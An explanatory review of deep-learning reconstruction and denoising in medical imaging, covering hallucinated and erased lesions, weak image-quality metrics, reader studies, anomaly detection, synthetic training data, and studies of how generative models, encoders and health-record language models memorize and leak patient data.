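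Cryo-electron microscopy suits the method well, because the microscope records a series of very noisy images of the same object. Most patients have only one scan, but an engineer who knows the noise distribution can still make two usable copies from it. If the noise is Gaussian, the engineer draws fresh noise w with the same variance and computes y + w/3 and y − 3w from the scan y. The covariance between the errors in the two copies is the variance of the original noise minus the variance of w, which is zero. Because the noise is Gaussian, the errors are therefore independent. If the engineer underestimates the variance, some covariance remains and the network learns to preserve part of the noise.

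*Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025) applied a related method to noisy scans of newborns from a small scanner in an intensive care unit. The method estimates the noise from an empty corner of each image, adds more noise, and trains a network to recover the original scan. This network was used to clean the training images for a diffusion model, which did not clearly reduce the diffusion model's average error. In one example, the model trained on uncleaned images had the lower error but drew more false structure in the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces of the brain.

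CT poses a harder problem because reconstruction spreads noise over neighbouring pixels. *One Step Is Optimal* (Sereda and Jha, 2026) compared training methods on low-dose abdominal scans, using the same network for each. Noise2Void, which hides single pixels and predicts them from their neighbours, assumes that each pixel's noise is independent. On CT, the neighbours partly reveal the hidden pixel's noise, so the network restores some of it. Noise2Void reduced the squared error by about a tenth. Noise2Sim, which pairs similar patches from different places in the image, reduced it by about a third, and training on full-dose scans reduced it by more than 60%. A hospital without full-dose scans to train on therefore loses a good deal of accuracy, at least by this measure.

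### A lesion with a 2% chance

Suppose healthy tissue has an intensity of 100 and a lesion has an intensity of 150, and that, given its surroundings, a missing patch has a 2% chance of containing a lesion. A network trained with squared error fills the patch with the average, 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 150 = 101. No reader could distinguish this from healthy tissue, so the network erases every real lesion in such patches.

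A diffusion model that has learned the correct probabilities fills the missing patch with either 100 or 150, and it draws the lesion in 2% of its outputs. Because the patch is entirely missing, the output doesn't depend on what is really there, so the model misses 98% of real lesions and adds one to 2% of healthy patches. Among 10,000 patients, 200 have a lesion and the model draws about 200, but on average 196 of those are in healthy patients. Checking only how common lesions are in the restored images would not reveal these errors.

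Averaging several outputs, as the newborn MRI team did with five, reduces the error but makes the result more like the first kind of picture again. In this example, about one in ten averages would contain a trace of a lesion, usually with an intensity of 110.

A faster or lower-radiation scan usually still measures something about each patch. Suppose it gives a crude reading, bright or dark, that is correct 90% of the time for both lesions and healthy tissue. After a bright reading, the chance of a lesion is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or 15.5%, so the averaging model draws 107.8. The table shows how the results change as the reading becomes more accurate.

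| Reading of the patch | Averaging model's output after a bright reading | Real lesions the sampling model misses | Healthy patches where it draws a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 (no reading) | 98% | 2% |
| Correct 90% of the time | 107.8 | 86% | 1.8% |
| Correct 99% of the time | 133.4 | 34% | 0.7% |
| Correct 99.9% of the time | 147.7 | 5% | 0.1% |

Both errors shrink as the measurement becomes more accurate, but a rare finding needs a very accurate measurement. At 99% accuracy, the averaging model can invent lesions too. It draws a visible spot with a value of 133.4 after every bright reading, and a third of those patches are healthy. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review, warns that the risk of hallucination rises as scanners take fewer measurements, which agrees with this calculation.

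The lesion rate the network learned also matters. Suppose a specialist clinic uses the model on patients of whom 20% have a lesion. With the 99% reading, the model still misses 34% of the lesions because it learned a rate of 2%. A model with the correct rate would miss about 5%.

### Why image-quality scores hardly change

Developers usually grade a restored image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is the squared error over the whole image expressed on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB). Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculated how much this score changes when a lesion disappears. If the lesion fills a fraction f of the volume, and the squared error inside it is r times the error elsewhere, the PSNR falls by

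10 × log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1)) dB.

A small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, just under 6 millimetres across, occupies a fraction f of about 0.00007 of a 1.4-litre brain. Even if the error inside the lesion is 100 times the error elsewhere, the PSNR falls by only 0.03 dB. The full-dose training in Sereda and Jha's comparison raised the PSNR by about 4 dB, so a network could erase such a stroke and still show a large gain. The factor of 100 is an assumption, and the calculation does not show how often networks erase strokes.

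Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction. Only 18 recorded both an image-quality score and an assessment by human readers on the same data, and none reported a rank correlation between the two. Hallucination was among the problems recorded in 39% of the studies of generative methods and 47% of those of self-supervised methods. Human readers assessed the images in 11.3% of the generative studies and none of the self-supervised ones. The team took most of this information from titles and abstracts, so the true numbers may be higher.

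### Inserted lesions and flagged patches

Researchers can measure lost findings by inserting lesions at known positions. Sereda and Jha added round lesions of three brightness levels to low-dose CT scans, at six sites per slice, and denoised the scans. Instead of a human reader, they used a model observer, a formula that is given the lesion's appearance and possible location and scores how strongly the image suggests the lesion is there. Detectability is the difference between the average scores with and without the lesion, in standard deviations.

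Detectability of the brightest lesions, at 160 Hounsfield units (the CT scale of density), fell in all 27 runs, by 7% to 8% on average. It barely changed for lesions of 40 and 80 units. Networks trained on full-dose scans had raised the PSNR by about 4 dB, so the two measures disagree. But the loss would hardly matter to this observer, whose detectability for the brightest lesions was 6.06 before denoising. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC for these lesions was above 0.9999 both before and after the loss. For the faintest lesions, it was about 0.86 both before and after. The experiment is therefore better evidence that denoising brought little diagnostic benefit than that it did harm. There was little to gain, since even the full-dose scans were only about 2% better than the low-dose ones.

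Sereda and Jha also applied the observer to places without lesions to test for invented ones, and found no clear increase. The review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts problems mainly with small, faint lesions at very low doses, where the noise scores can still look good. The two do not necessarily conflict, because lesions in the experiment's scans were already almost as detectable as in full-dose scans.

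A test with inserted lesions can miss unexpected errors, such as a false blood vessel. Kc and colleagues at the FDA developed a program that searches for errors more generally. It cuts the restored image and a full-quality reference into matching patches and measures how well each pair agrees, from coarse shapes to fine detail. It flags a patch if the pair disagrees at too coarse a level. To set that limit, the team marked false structures in five images after consulting a medical officer.

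They tested a network that sharpens CT images with a quarter of the normal resolution in each direction. In one case, it turned a single loop of bowel into two. The program flagged 3.7% of patches (about two per image) when the test images had the smooth processing used in training, and 6.5% (about four per image) when they had sharper processing. The team attributes the increase to the unfamiliar processing. But a second network, which the paper describes as trained on sharp images, also had more flagged patches on sharp images than on smooth ones (7.5% against 4.2%), so sharp images may be harder to restore or easier to flag.

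These percentages are only approximate error rates, because the program missed some false structures that the team could see and may have flagged some patches that were correct. All the test images came from one patient, who also supplied the five images used to set the limit. The program needs a full-quality scan for comparison, so it can help a developer test a network but cannot check a new patient's accelerated scan.

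### What happened when radiologists read the scans

van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, asked eight radiologists to look for cancer in scans of 120 men, 25 of whom had a cancer that biopsy had shown to be significant. The team discarded part of the data from each scan to imitate an examination three or six times as fast, and a network reconstructed the image. Each radiologist read some scans at each speed, in sessions four weeks apart.

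The average AUROC was 0.86 for the normal scans, 0.82 for scans accelerated threefold and 0.80 for those accelerated sixfold. The radiologists nevertheless rated the threefold images as sharper and less noisy than the normal ones, and the sixfold images as about equal to the normal ones in overall quality. When they could also see an unaccelerated MRI image of another type, the AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.85.

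The paper reports no statistically significant loss of performance (p = 0.08), but this does not show that the fast scans are as good. Its confidence interval for the loss at sixfold acceleration runs from −0.05 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with a large loss or a small gain. A trial with many more cancers could narrow the interval. The paper gives the loss as 0.04, although its two averages differ by 0.06, and does not explain the discrepancy.

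The effect of deep-learning reconstruction on diagnosis may depend on the reader's experience. In *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography*, readers looked for recent strokes on CT. When deep-learning reconstruction replaced a conventional method, the residents' AUROC rose from 0.844 to 0.888, while the specialist neuroradiologists' fell from 0.911 to 0.857. No single reader's change was significant. The specialists may have relied on subtle texture that the network altered, but this can't be confirmed from the figures.

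Reconstruction can also reduce false findings. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* compared two deep-learning methods for showing cancer that has spread to the brain. The three readers reported 95, 166 and 71 false lesions with the older method, and 72, 133 and 39 with the newer one. The share of real lesions the readers found did not change significantly. Both methods use neural networks, so the comparison cannot show whether either is safer than conventional reconstruction.

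*Maintaining SUV Accuracy in Low-Count PET with PETfectior* (2025) tested a denoising product on positron emission tomography (PET), which shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. On one scanner model, the denoised half-signal images showed every lesion visible in the full-signal images, plus one false lesion. The paper also describes six lesions that appeared only in the denoised images. Experts judged that four of these were not false positives, and one matched a bone lesion visible on CT, so even a full-quality scan can be an imperfect reference.

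Many reader studies measure only how good the images look. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026), one neuroradiologist scored scans of 80 people and rated the images acquired twice as fast higher for sharpness and overall quality. A second, who scored 21, found no difference except that the normal-speed scans were less noisy. These scores don't show whether anyone would have missed a stroke, and the prostate study gives a reason not to infer this from appearance.

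### Checking a scan when nobody has the true image

The most common safeguard is to calculate what the scanner would have measured if the restored image were correct, and reject the image if this differs too much from what the scanner did measure. Mai and colleagues point out that incorrect images can pass this check. For example, suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two neighbouring patches, and the sum is 250. The patches could be 100 and 150, 150 and 100, or 125 and 125. All three images fit the measurement, but if the first is correct, the second puts the lesion in the wrong patch and the third smears it over both.

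The check would still reject an image with 100 in both patches, so it prevents some erasures. But every measurement the scanner skips leaves more ways to change the image without affecting the fit, so the check is weakest for the fastest scans. Mai and colleagues suggest separating out the part of the image that the measurements do not determine and inspecting it, which none of the 263 studies in their review had done. Kc and colleagues did use a map of this kind for brain scans of five children, restored by a network that had trained on adults. Computing such a map requires a full mathematical description of the scanner, which developers do not always have.

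An uncertainty map shows how uncertain a network's output is at each pixel. In an example from *QUTCC* (2025), two methods for accelerated MRI produced a feature that was not in the true image, and both maps showed high uncertainty there. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) presents similar maps for one healthy and three abnormal brains scanned at four times the normal speed. High uncertainty roughly coincided with large errors and, in one brain, with the diseased region. These are selected examples, so they do not show what share of false or missing lesions a map would flag.

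Mai and colleagues object that a network can show low uncertainty exactly where it has removed a lesion, and the earlier example supports them. Without a reading of the patch, the standard deviation of its intensity is 7, which an uncertainty map could display. With a reading that is 99% accurate, the standard deviation is about 24 if the reading is bright but only 0.7 if it is dark. One lesion in a hundred produces a dark reading, and the network then erases it with almost no uncertainty. The map also depends on the probabilities learned in training, so a network trained without examples of a certain kind of lesion may assign it zero probability.

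Xia and colleagues suggest that experts who score an image for false findings should also mark the position of each suspected one and briefly describe it, because a score alone gives too little information. They caution that even experienced readers can be misled without a reference image. To check a doubtful finding in a real patient, a hospital may have to repeat the scan at normal speed or use another kind of scan.

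### Finding disease by restoring a healthy version

Researchers can also use a network's tendency to erase lesions as a way to detect them:

1. Train a network to restore scans that experts have judged normal.
2. Hide part of a new patient's scan, or add noise to it, and have the network restore it.
3. Subtract the restored scan from the original and flag every place where the difference exceeds a threshold.

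The method doesn't require anyone to outline lesions for training, and in principle it can find diseases that nobody had in mind. In the earlier example, a network trained only on healthy tissue fills the hidden patch with a value of 100. If the patch contains a lesion with a value of 150, the difference is 50.

Healthy tissue varies too. Suppose that intensities average 100 in healthy patches and 150 in lesions, both with a standard deviation of 15. If the method flags patches more than 30 above the healthy average, it misses 9% of lesions and flags 2.3% of healthy patches, which is four or five false alarms in a healthy scan of 196 patches. Raising the threshold to 45 reduces this to about one false alarm in every four healthy scans, but the method then misses 37% of lesions. The choice of threshold therefore trades missed lesions against false alarms, and measuring these error rates requires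 scans in which experts have already marked the lesions.

Experts also decide what counts as normal. If 30% of the scans they call normal have a common age-related spot at the same place, with a pixel value of 150 where the other scans have 100, a network trained with squared error restores that place as the average, 115. A new patient's spot then differs from the restored image by only 35, so a threshold of 45 would usually miss it. Excluding everyone with such spots from the training data makes the spots detectable, but the method may then flag a large share of healthy older people.

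The restoring step can fail in two ways. If too much of the lesion remains visible in the input, the network may reproduce it, and the subtraction then removes it from the difference image. If the program hides too much of the scan or adds too much noise, the network may redraw healthy folds and vessels in slightly different places, which creates many false alarms in the difference image. A new scanner can also cause these false alarms. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* proposes using high uncertainty, instead of a large difference, as the sign of an anomaly. This also requires a threshold, and the paper's examples do not show how many lesions the method would miss.

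### Synthetic images as training data

Diffusion models can also produce extra images for training a classifier. A false lesion in such an image can teach the classifier the wrong signs of a disease, even though it does not mislead a radiologist directly. The generator can vary and recombine its training images, which may help a classifier, but it cannot supply a form of the disease missing from them.

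Training classifiers on synthetic skin lesion images has had mixed results, according to the survey of earlier work in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh, 2026). In a 2018 experiment by Bissoto and colleagues, only one of eight mixtures of real and synthetic images gave a higher AUROC than real images alone, and several gave a lower one. In 2021, Bissoto and colleagues found that synthetic images helped on test images unlike the training set but not on the standard test.

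Expert review seems to make synthetic images more useful for training diagnostic models. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that diffusion models often drew skin diseases incorrectly, and that adding these images to the training data made diagnosis worse. After the team corrected the generator with expert feedback, accuracy rose by 9 to 14 percentage points. In a 2026 study by Nagi and colleagues, children's dermatologists approved or rejected each synthetic image. Training with the approved images worked better than training with real images alone or with all the synthetic ones. The gain was largest for patients with dark skin, but there were only seven of them.

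Kumarasinghe and colleagues generated 275,472 images of seven kinds of skin lesion and used 16 automatic quality scores, one at a time, to select training images. No score worked best for every kind of lesion. Selecting by Fréchet inception distance, the usual score for image generators, gave the best classifier for vascular lesions but was no better than choosing at random for dermatofibroma, a benign growth and the rarest class.

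The team then weighted the scores separately for each class, according to how well the resulting classifiers performed. They evaluated this with an F₂ score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to finding real cases than to avoiding false alarms. For their main classifier, the score was 0.014 to 0.016 higher than with selection by Fréchet inception distance, and about 0.03 higher than with random selection. A second type of classifier, ResNet-50, did not benefit. These figures measure the benefit of choosing synthetic images well, so they don't show whether a hospital should add such images to its real ones at all.

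Researchers want synthetic images mainly for rare conditions, which are also the hardest for a generator to produce well. The training set contained 5,364 photographs of ordinary moles but only 92 of dermatofibromas, so every synthetic dermatofibroma is based largely on those 92. Even thousands of synthetic images may therefore show little of how the condition varies between patients. With so few examples, the generator may also copy real photographs, so the team removes synthetic images that resemble one too closely.

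## Privacy tests: when models reproduce the patients they were trained on

Hospitals that cannot share patients' scans sometimes hope to share synthetic ones instead. This protects patients only if the generator does not reproduce the scans it was trained on. Researchers have tested image generators for such copies. They have also tested encoders, health-record models and language models, which can reveal patient information without generating an image.

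### Why a perfect denoiser returns its training images

A denoiser learns to output an average of possible clean images. Ideally, this average would cover the whole population of patients, but the training program can only draw clean images from its training set. Suppose it picks one of n training examples at random and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to produce the input y. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it picked example xᵢ is proportional to

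exp(−distance² / 2σ²),

where the distance is between y and xᵢ. The output with the lowest training loss is the average of the training examples, weighted by these probabilities.

If a training set has only two examples, 0 and 1, and the input is 0.3, the squared distances are 0.09 and 0.49. At σ = 1, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so the best output is 0.45. At σ = 0.5, the best output is 0.31. At σ = 0.1, the weight on 1 is about two in a billion, so the best output is almost exactly the training example 0.

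A diffusion model starts with heavy noise and finishes with very light noise. An ideal denoiser therefore begins with a blend of many training images and ends with a single one, so every image it generates is a copy. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, note that copying is inevitable unless the number of training images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real generators often produce new images from much smaller training sets, so they cannot be ideal denoisers.

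### Why training often stops short of copying

To find out when copying begins, Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

A network with 4 million parameters produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many photographs it was trained on. It began producing copies after about 300 steps per training photograph. Copying would therefore begin at about 300,000 steps with 1,000 photographs, and at about 3 million with 10,000. Between these two points the model produces good new faces, and this period lengthens as the training set grows. With fewer than about 330 photographs, copying would begin before the faces were good.

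Copying began later with larger training sets, even when the team used the whole set at every step so that the network saw each photograph equally often regardless of the set's size. The delay was therefore not only due to the network seeing each photograph less often in a larger set.

Their explanation is that the ideal denoiser for a finite training set is a very irregular function when the noise is light. In the example with 0 and 1, the ideal output at σ = 0.1 jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as the input passes 0.5. The slope there is 25, compared with 0.25 at σ = 1. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first and steep jumps much later. Until then, the network's output is close to the average for the whole population, which is what the developer wants.

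Wider networks reached both stages sooner. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network cannot represent all the jumps and does not memorize, even after very long training.

A hospital cannot use 300 steps per image as a safety limit, because the experiments used tiny photographs and networks of at most 16 million parameters, and most developers use a different training algorithm. In tests of that algorithm on artificial data, the same two stages appeared after far fewer steps.

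### Copies among synthetic scans

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, looked for copies of training images in the output of models trained on four medical datasets: 242 small CT volumes around coronary artery plaques, 904 knee MRI scans, 1,000 brain MRI scans and 10,000 chest X-rays. They trained latent diffusion models, which add and remove noise in an autoencoder's compressed representation instead of in the pixels. They used two designs, MedDiff and MONAI, for the three-dimensional scans and a version of MONAI for the X-rays.

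Each model generated as many images as it had trained on. Averaged over the seven models, 37.2% of the training images had a copy among the outputs, and 68.7% of the outputs were flagged as copies. The second figure is higher because a model can copy the same scan repeatedly. For example, about 222 of MedDiff's coronary volumes were flagged, but they copied only about 106 of the 242 training volumes.

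These figures depend on what counts as a copy. The team used contrastive learning to train an encoder that gives similar representations to a scan and its flipped or rotated versions. They measured the similarity of two images by the correlation between their representations. For each training scan, they found the highest correlation with any real scan in a held-out set, and they used the 95th percentile of these values as the threshold. A generated image counts as a copy if its correlation with a training scan is above this threshold.

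The test is set up so that 5% of training scans have a held-out real scan similar enough to count as a "copy", so a result near 5% is not evidence of memorization. The chance rate may be higher for the coronary and knee scans, because the synthetic set was about four times as large as the held-out set, which gave more chances of a close match. CCE-GAN, another generator the team tested, produced unrealistic knee scans that mostly had little in common with the training scans, yet the test counted 12.3% of the training scans as memorized.

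The team checked the threshold in three ways:

- A person labelled 100 pairs of training and synthetic images for each of six models. The test found 81% to 100% of the copies and wrongly flagged 5% to 15% of the other images.
- The team ran the test on real images that the generator had never seen, so every match was a false alarm. It flagged 2.2% of the brain scans and 5.9% of the X-rays. With twice as many synthetic images to compare, these rates rose to 4.6% and 9.5%.
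- Two experts graded 125 flagged images. They rejected 15 and 13 of them as copies. One expert considered 26 to be exact apart from changes such as flipping or brightness, and the other 61. The rest had small structural differences, such as missing vessels or a different plaque.

The false alarms are too few to explain the main result. Many of the "copies" are close imitations rather than exact duplicates, but they can still endanger privacy. Although a synthetic scan carries no name, Dar and colleagues cite earlier work that matched X-rays of the same patient taken at different times, even when the patient's condition had changed. Someone who already had one of a patient's X-rays might therefore recognise a synthetic copy of another and learn what it shows.

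### Do other generators copy less?

Dar and colleagues' results for three-dimensional scans do not support their conclusion that latent diffusion models memorize more than the other generators they tested. One of the others was a VQVAE transformer, which compresses a scan into a sequence of codes and learns to predict the next code, much as GPT-1 predicts the next word. In each cell of the table, the first percentage is the share of training scans with a copy, and the second is the share of outputs flagged as copies.

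| Training set | MedDiff | MONAI | VQVAE transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT | 43.8% / 91.7% | 40.5% / 83.1% | 49.6% / 66.1% |
| Knee MRI | 40.2% / 76.1% | 48.3% / 87.4% | 58.3% / 83.3% |
| Brain MRI | 24.8% / 37.3% | 30.8% / 51.0% | 40.2% / 57.5% |

The transformer memorized a larger share of the training scans than either diffusion model in all three collections. It also produced the highest share of copies in the brain scan collection, but not in the other two. Choosing this transformer over a diffusion model would not be enough to protect a hospital's patients.

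The X-ray results fit the team's conclusion better. The diffusion model memorized 32.6% of the training images, compared with 3.2% for a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The GAN's figure was below the false-alarm rate for unseen X-rays, and radiologists rated its images close to the diffusion model's. The transformer's figure was also low, at 2.6%, but its X-rays were too poor to be useful.

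### Data size, training time and altered images

Dar and colleagues also trained the MONAI models on different numbers of images. In one experiment, every model made the same number of passes through its training set. In another, every model trained for the same number of steps, so models trained on more images saw each one less often.

| Training images | Memorized, same passes | Outputs that are copies, same passes | Memorized, same steps | Outputs that are copies, same steps |
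|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 1,000 | 14.3% | 24.8% | 28.4% | 47.6% |
| Brain, 2,000 | 12.8% | 29.8% | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Brain, 5,000 | 7.4% | 32.4% | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| X-ray, 5,000 | 54.7% | 68.6% | 54.7% | 68.6% |
| X-ray, 10,000 | 33.2% | 51.4% | 11.2% | 13.9% |
| X-ray, 20,000 | 17.7% | 39.9% | 5.7% | 9.8% |

A larger training set made the model less likely to copy any particular scan. But with the same number of passes through the data, the total number of memorized scans rose from 143 to 368 for the brain scans and from about 2,700 to 3,500 for the X-rays. Keeping the number of training steps constant reduced copying much more, which agrees with Bonnaire and colleagues' finding that copying depends on the number of steps per training image.

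Longer training increased the number of memorized scans in all four collections. The usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance, did not reliably show when to stop. For X-rays, it stopped improving after 33,000 steps and then fluctuated, while memorization kept rising. A developer who monitors only image quality may therefore train much longer than necessary and put more patients' privacy at risk.

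Randomly flipping and slightly rotating the training images reduced copying. For X-rays, the share memorized fell from 32.6% to 5.6%, about the rate of false alarms. For coronary scans, it fell only from 40.5% to 36.0%, and some outputs were flipped or rotated copies. Image quality could also decline. Some altered brain scans led the model to produce unrealistic anatomy, and some synthetic X-rays lacked a wire or had a blurred "L" marker where the training image had a clear one.

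Smaller networks memorized less in three of the four collections. For X-rays, a network with 25 million parameters memorized 5.1% of the images, compared with 32.6% for one with 171 million. Network size made little difference on the 242 coronary volumes, perhaps because the collection was small enough for even the smallest network to store.

The risk also depends on how many images the hospital releases. When the brain model generated 500, 1,000 and 2,000 scans, the share of training scans with a copy rose from 20.8% to 31.5% to 49.7%. False alarms rose too, but far less. Releasing the generator may be riskier than releasing a fixed set of checked images, because anyone who has it can generate as many images as they like.

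### What an encoder can reveal without drawing anything

An encoder outputs only a list of numbers, but these may contain details of a training image that are not visible in the input. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, tested this with everyday photographs from ImageNet:

1. Train two encoders in the same way on separate sets of photographs, A and B.
2. Take a photograph from A and cut out a piece of background that does not show the main object, such as a patch of water.
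3. Find the photographs in a third, public set whose representations are most similar to the crop's.
4. Guess the hidden object from the labels of these neighbours.

Some guesses are easy without memorization, since water often surrounds a water bird. The encoder trained on B never saw the photograph, so its accuracy measures how often such general knowledge is enough. If the encoder trained on A guesses correctly more often, it must have stored something about the individual photographs.

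The team focused on VICReg, a method that matches different views of an image. After 1,000 passes through the training set, the encoder trained on A revealed the object and the other encoder did not in more than 15% of the photographs. The reverse happened in less than 5%, which roughly indicates how often chance produces such a difference. The team concludes that VICReg had memorized at least 10% of its training set. In one case, the neighbours matched the species of badger, although ImageNet's labels don't distinguish between European and American badgers.

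The team's main score is the difference in accuracy between the two encoders on the 20% of photographs where each is most confident. It rose from under 10 percentage points after 250 passes to over 30 after 1,000. A developer using a linear probe would not have noticed the change, because the gap between the probe's accuracy on training and test images hardly changed over this period. With the number of passes fixed, the score was about the same for 100,000 and 500,000 photographs, so a large archive does not guarantee privacy.

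Among methods that match views, Barlow Twins scored about as high as VICReg, while SimCLR and BYOL scored much lower. Most of these results come from the output of extra layers that engineers usually discard after pre-training. Discarding them reduced VICReg's score considerably, but the team could still reconstruct some training images. Fine-tuning on the same photographs lowered the score at first, but after 20 passes it was almost back to its original level.

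This attack requires a piece of the training image, which an outsider will rarely have. A membership test requires the whole image and checks only whether it was in the training set. With a masked autoencoder, the tester can hide patches of the image and check whether the network restores them unusually well. If only the encoder is available, the tester can check whether it gives altered copies of the image unusually similar representations. Membership alone can reveal a diagnosis. For example, finding that a person's image was used to pre-train RETFound would suggest that the person has diabetes, because most of the model's pre-training images came from patients with diabetes.

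### When memorized images are also useful

Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024) developed a measure of memorization that needs no labels and also works for masked autoencoders in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*. They train some encoders with a given image and others without it, then compare how far apart each encoder places altered copies of the image. If the average distance is 0.5 for encoders that never saw the image and 0.2 for those that did, the memorization score is the difference, 0.3. The team then rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1.

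On CIFAR-10, the average score was 0.307 for a masked autoencoder and 0.334 for DINO. By the test of Meehan and colleagues, however, the masked autoencoder memorized more images than DINO, 27.4% compared with 25.5%. The choice between these methods therefore seems to matter little for privacy. For images that neither group of encoders had seen, the score averaged 0.10 instead of the expected zero. This offset is unexplained, and it makes a modest score for a single image weak evidence of memorization.

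Atypical images had the highest memorization scores. To find out whether they were useful, the team retrained a masked autoencoder without the most memorized images. Accuracy on three image collections fell more than it did after removing the same number of random images. The effect was smaller in a test of outlining objects. The score for overlap between predicted and true outlines was 45.4 with all the images, 43.8 without the 20,000 most memorized ones, and 44.4 without 20,000 random ones.

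The paper's title claims that memorization improves later performance, but the experiment shows only that deleting the most memorized images reduces it. These atypical images may help because they contain something the other images lack, even if memorizing their individual details is of no use. In a medical archive, the deleted images might include those of patients with rare diseases, whom the model most needs to learn from and whose records are easiest to identify. Neither study tested medical encoders, so it is still unknown how much RETFound or a similar network has memorized.

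### Health records: memory or a good guess?

A model that predicts a patient's diagnosis may have memorized the patient's record or made a sensible medical inference. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart. They tested EHRMamba2, which learns to continue sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. Its training data came from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records with names and other identifiers removed.

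The team gave the model a patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, and generated many continuations. They removed codes directly related to the sensitive diagnosis from the input and checked whether the model produced that diagnosis. They flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

| Sensitive diagnosis | AUROC, age only | AUROC, 10 codes | AUROC, 50 codes | Patients flagged with 50 codes | Correct among those flagged |
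|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.672 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.706 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0.604 | 0.669 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% |

Given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody. Its predictions improved with more codes, but so would those of a model that had memorized nothing. It predicted HIV for one patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is a reasonable medical inference. For another patient, a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department after falls, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. The team counts this as a failed test because the record contained no clear sign of alcohol abuse. But falls are a common result of heavy drinking, so the model may have learned a general pattern here too.

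To check suspicious cases, the team changed the patient's age and kept the rest of the input the same. A prediction based on general knowledge should change little for someone a year or two older, while one based on a memorized record might disappear. In the two examples shown, predictions were similar for people of similar ages, which suggests general knowledge.

Membership tests did not significantly distinguish patients in the training set from those outside it, and classifiers trained on the model's representations could not recover the sensitive diagnoses. These results are reassuring about this model, but a few patients could still be exposed even if the average result is good, so the team also entered diagnoses that occurred only once in the training data. Two of these diagnoses led to high predicted probabilities of a sensitive condition, but both, sedative dependence and a mild manic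 episode, already imply such a condition. The team also recommends separate tests for patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the collection and are easier to identify.

### Clinical notes and what the attacker already knows

A model trained on doctors' notes can reveal much more. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of American family practices. The notes still contained names and other identifying details. The team then asked the model to write notes about particular patients, giving it different amounts of information.

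When given only public details, such as age, gender and occupation, the model reproduced very little of the training notes and predicted sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. The team then supplied the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice location, all of which a relative or a billing clerk could find in an appointment reminder. With these details, the model copied text from the patient's notes in 95.9% of its outputs, drawing on an average of 2.81 different notes. The AUROC for recovering a diagnosis was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

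The audit includes a comparison that the health-record tests lacked. For each diagnosis, the team selected 400 patients, 100 for each combination of having or not having the diagnosis and being inside or outside the training set. They matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes, so an inference from age or sex would work equally well for patients inside and outside the training set. If the model identifies the diagnosis better for patients in the training set, the difference comes from having trained on their notes.

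The team counted a passage as copied if at least 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row matched the patient's notes. This count alone overstates the privacy harm, because about 36% of the copied tokens were standard phrases, such as section headings or lists of symptoms the patient did not have. It can also miss some harm, because a model can reveal that a patient has HIV by naming a drug or paraphrasing the history. The team therefore used another language model, GPT-5, to classify whether each output disclosed the diagnosis, and checked its classifications against human judgements.

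The results come from a deliberately unfavourable case, since every patient in the training set had at least one sensitive diagnosis. Doctors also often copy passages from one note to the next, and earlier research found that language models reproduce repeated text more readily. Ronaghi and colleagues contrast their results with a 2021 study by Lehman and colleagues, in which simple probes could not extract meaningful patient information from a BERT model trained on hospital notes. That study used a different kind of model and weaker attacks, so it provides little evidence about newer models that write text.

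### Defences and their costs

Removing names, birth dates and visit dates before training would probably weaken the attack on clinical notes, because an attacker could no longer use them to retrieve a particular patient's text. Removing repeated passages should also help. Neither step guarantees privacy, since an unusual combination of diseases may identify a patient without a name.

To reduce copying, the developer of an image generator can stop training early, use more patients, alter the training images or choose a smaller network. The developer can also filter copies out of the output, but Dar and colleagues' test found only 83% of the copied X-rays, so filtering a set with 1,000 copies would leave about 170 of them. A stricter threshold would catch more copies but discard more new images. This could be a problem for a rare disease, where the generator has few training examples and many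 of its outputs may resemble one of them.

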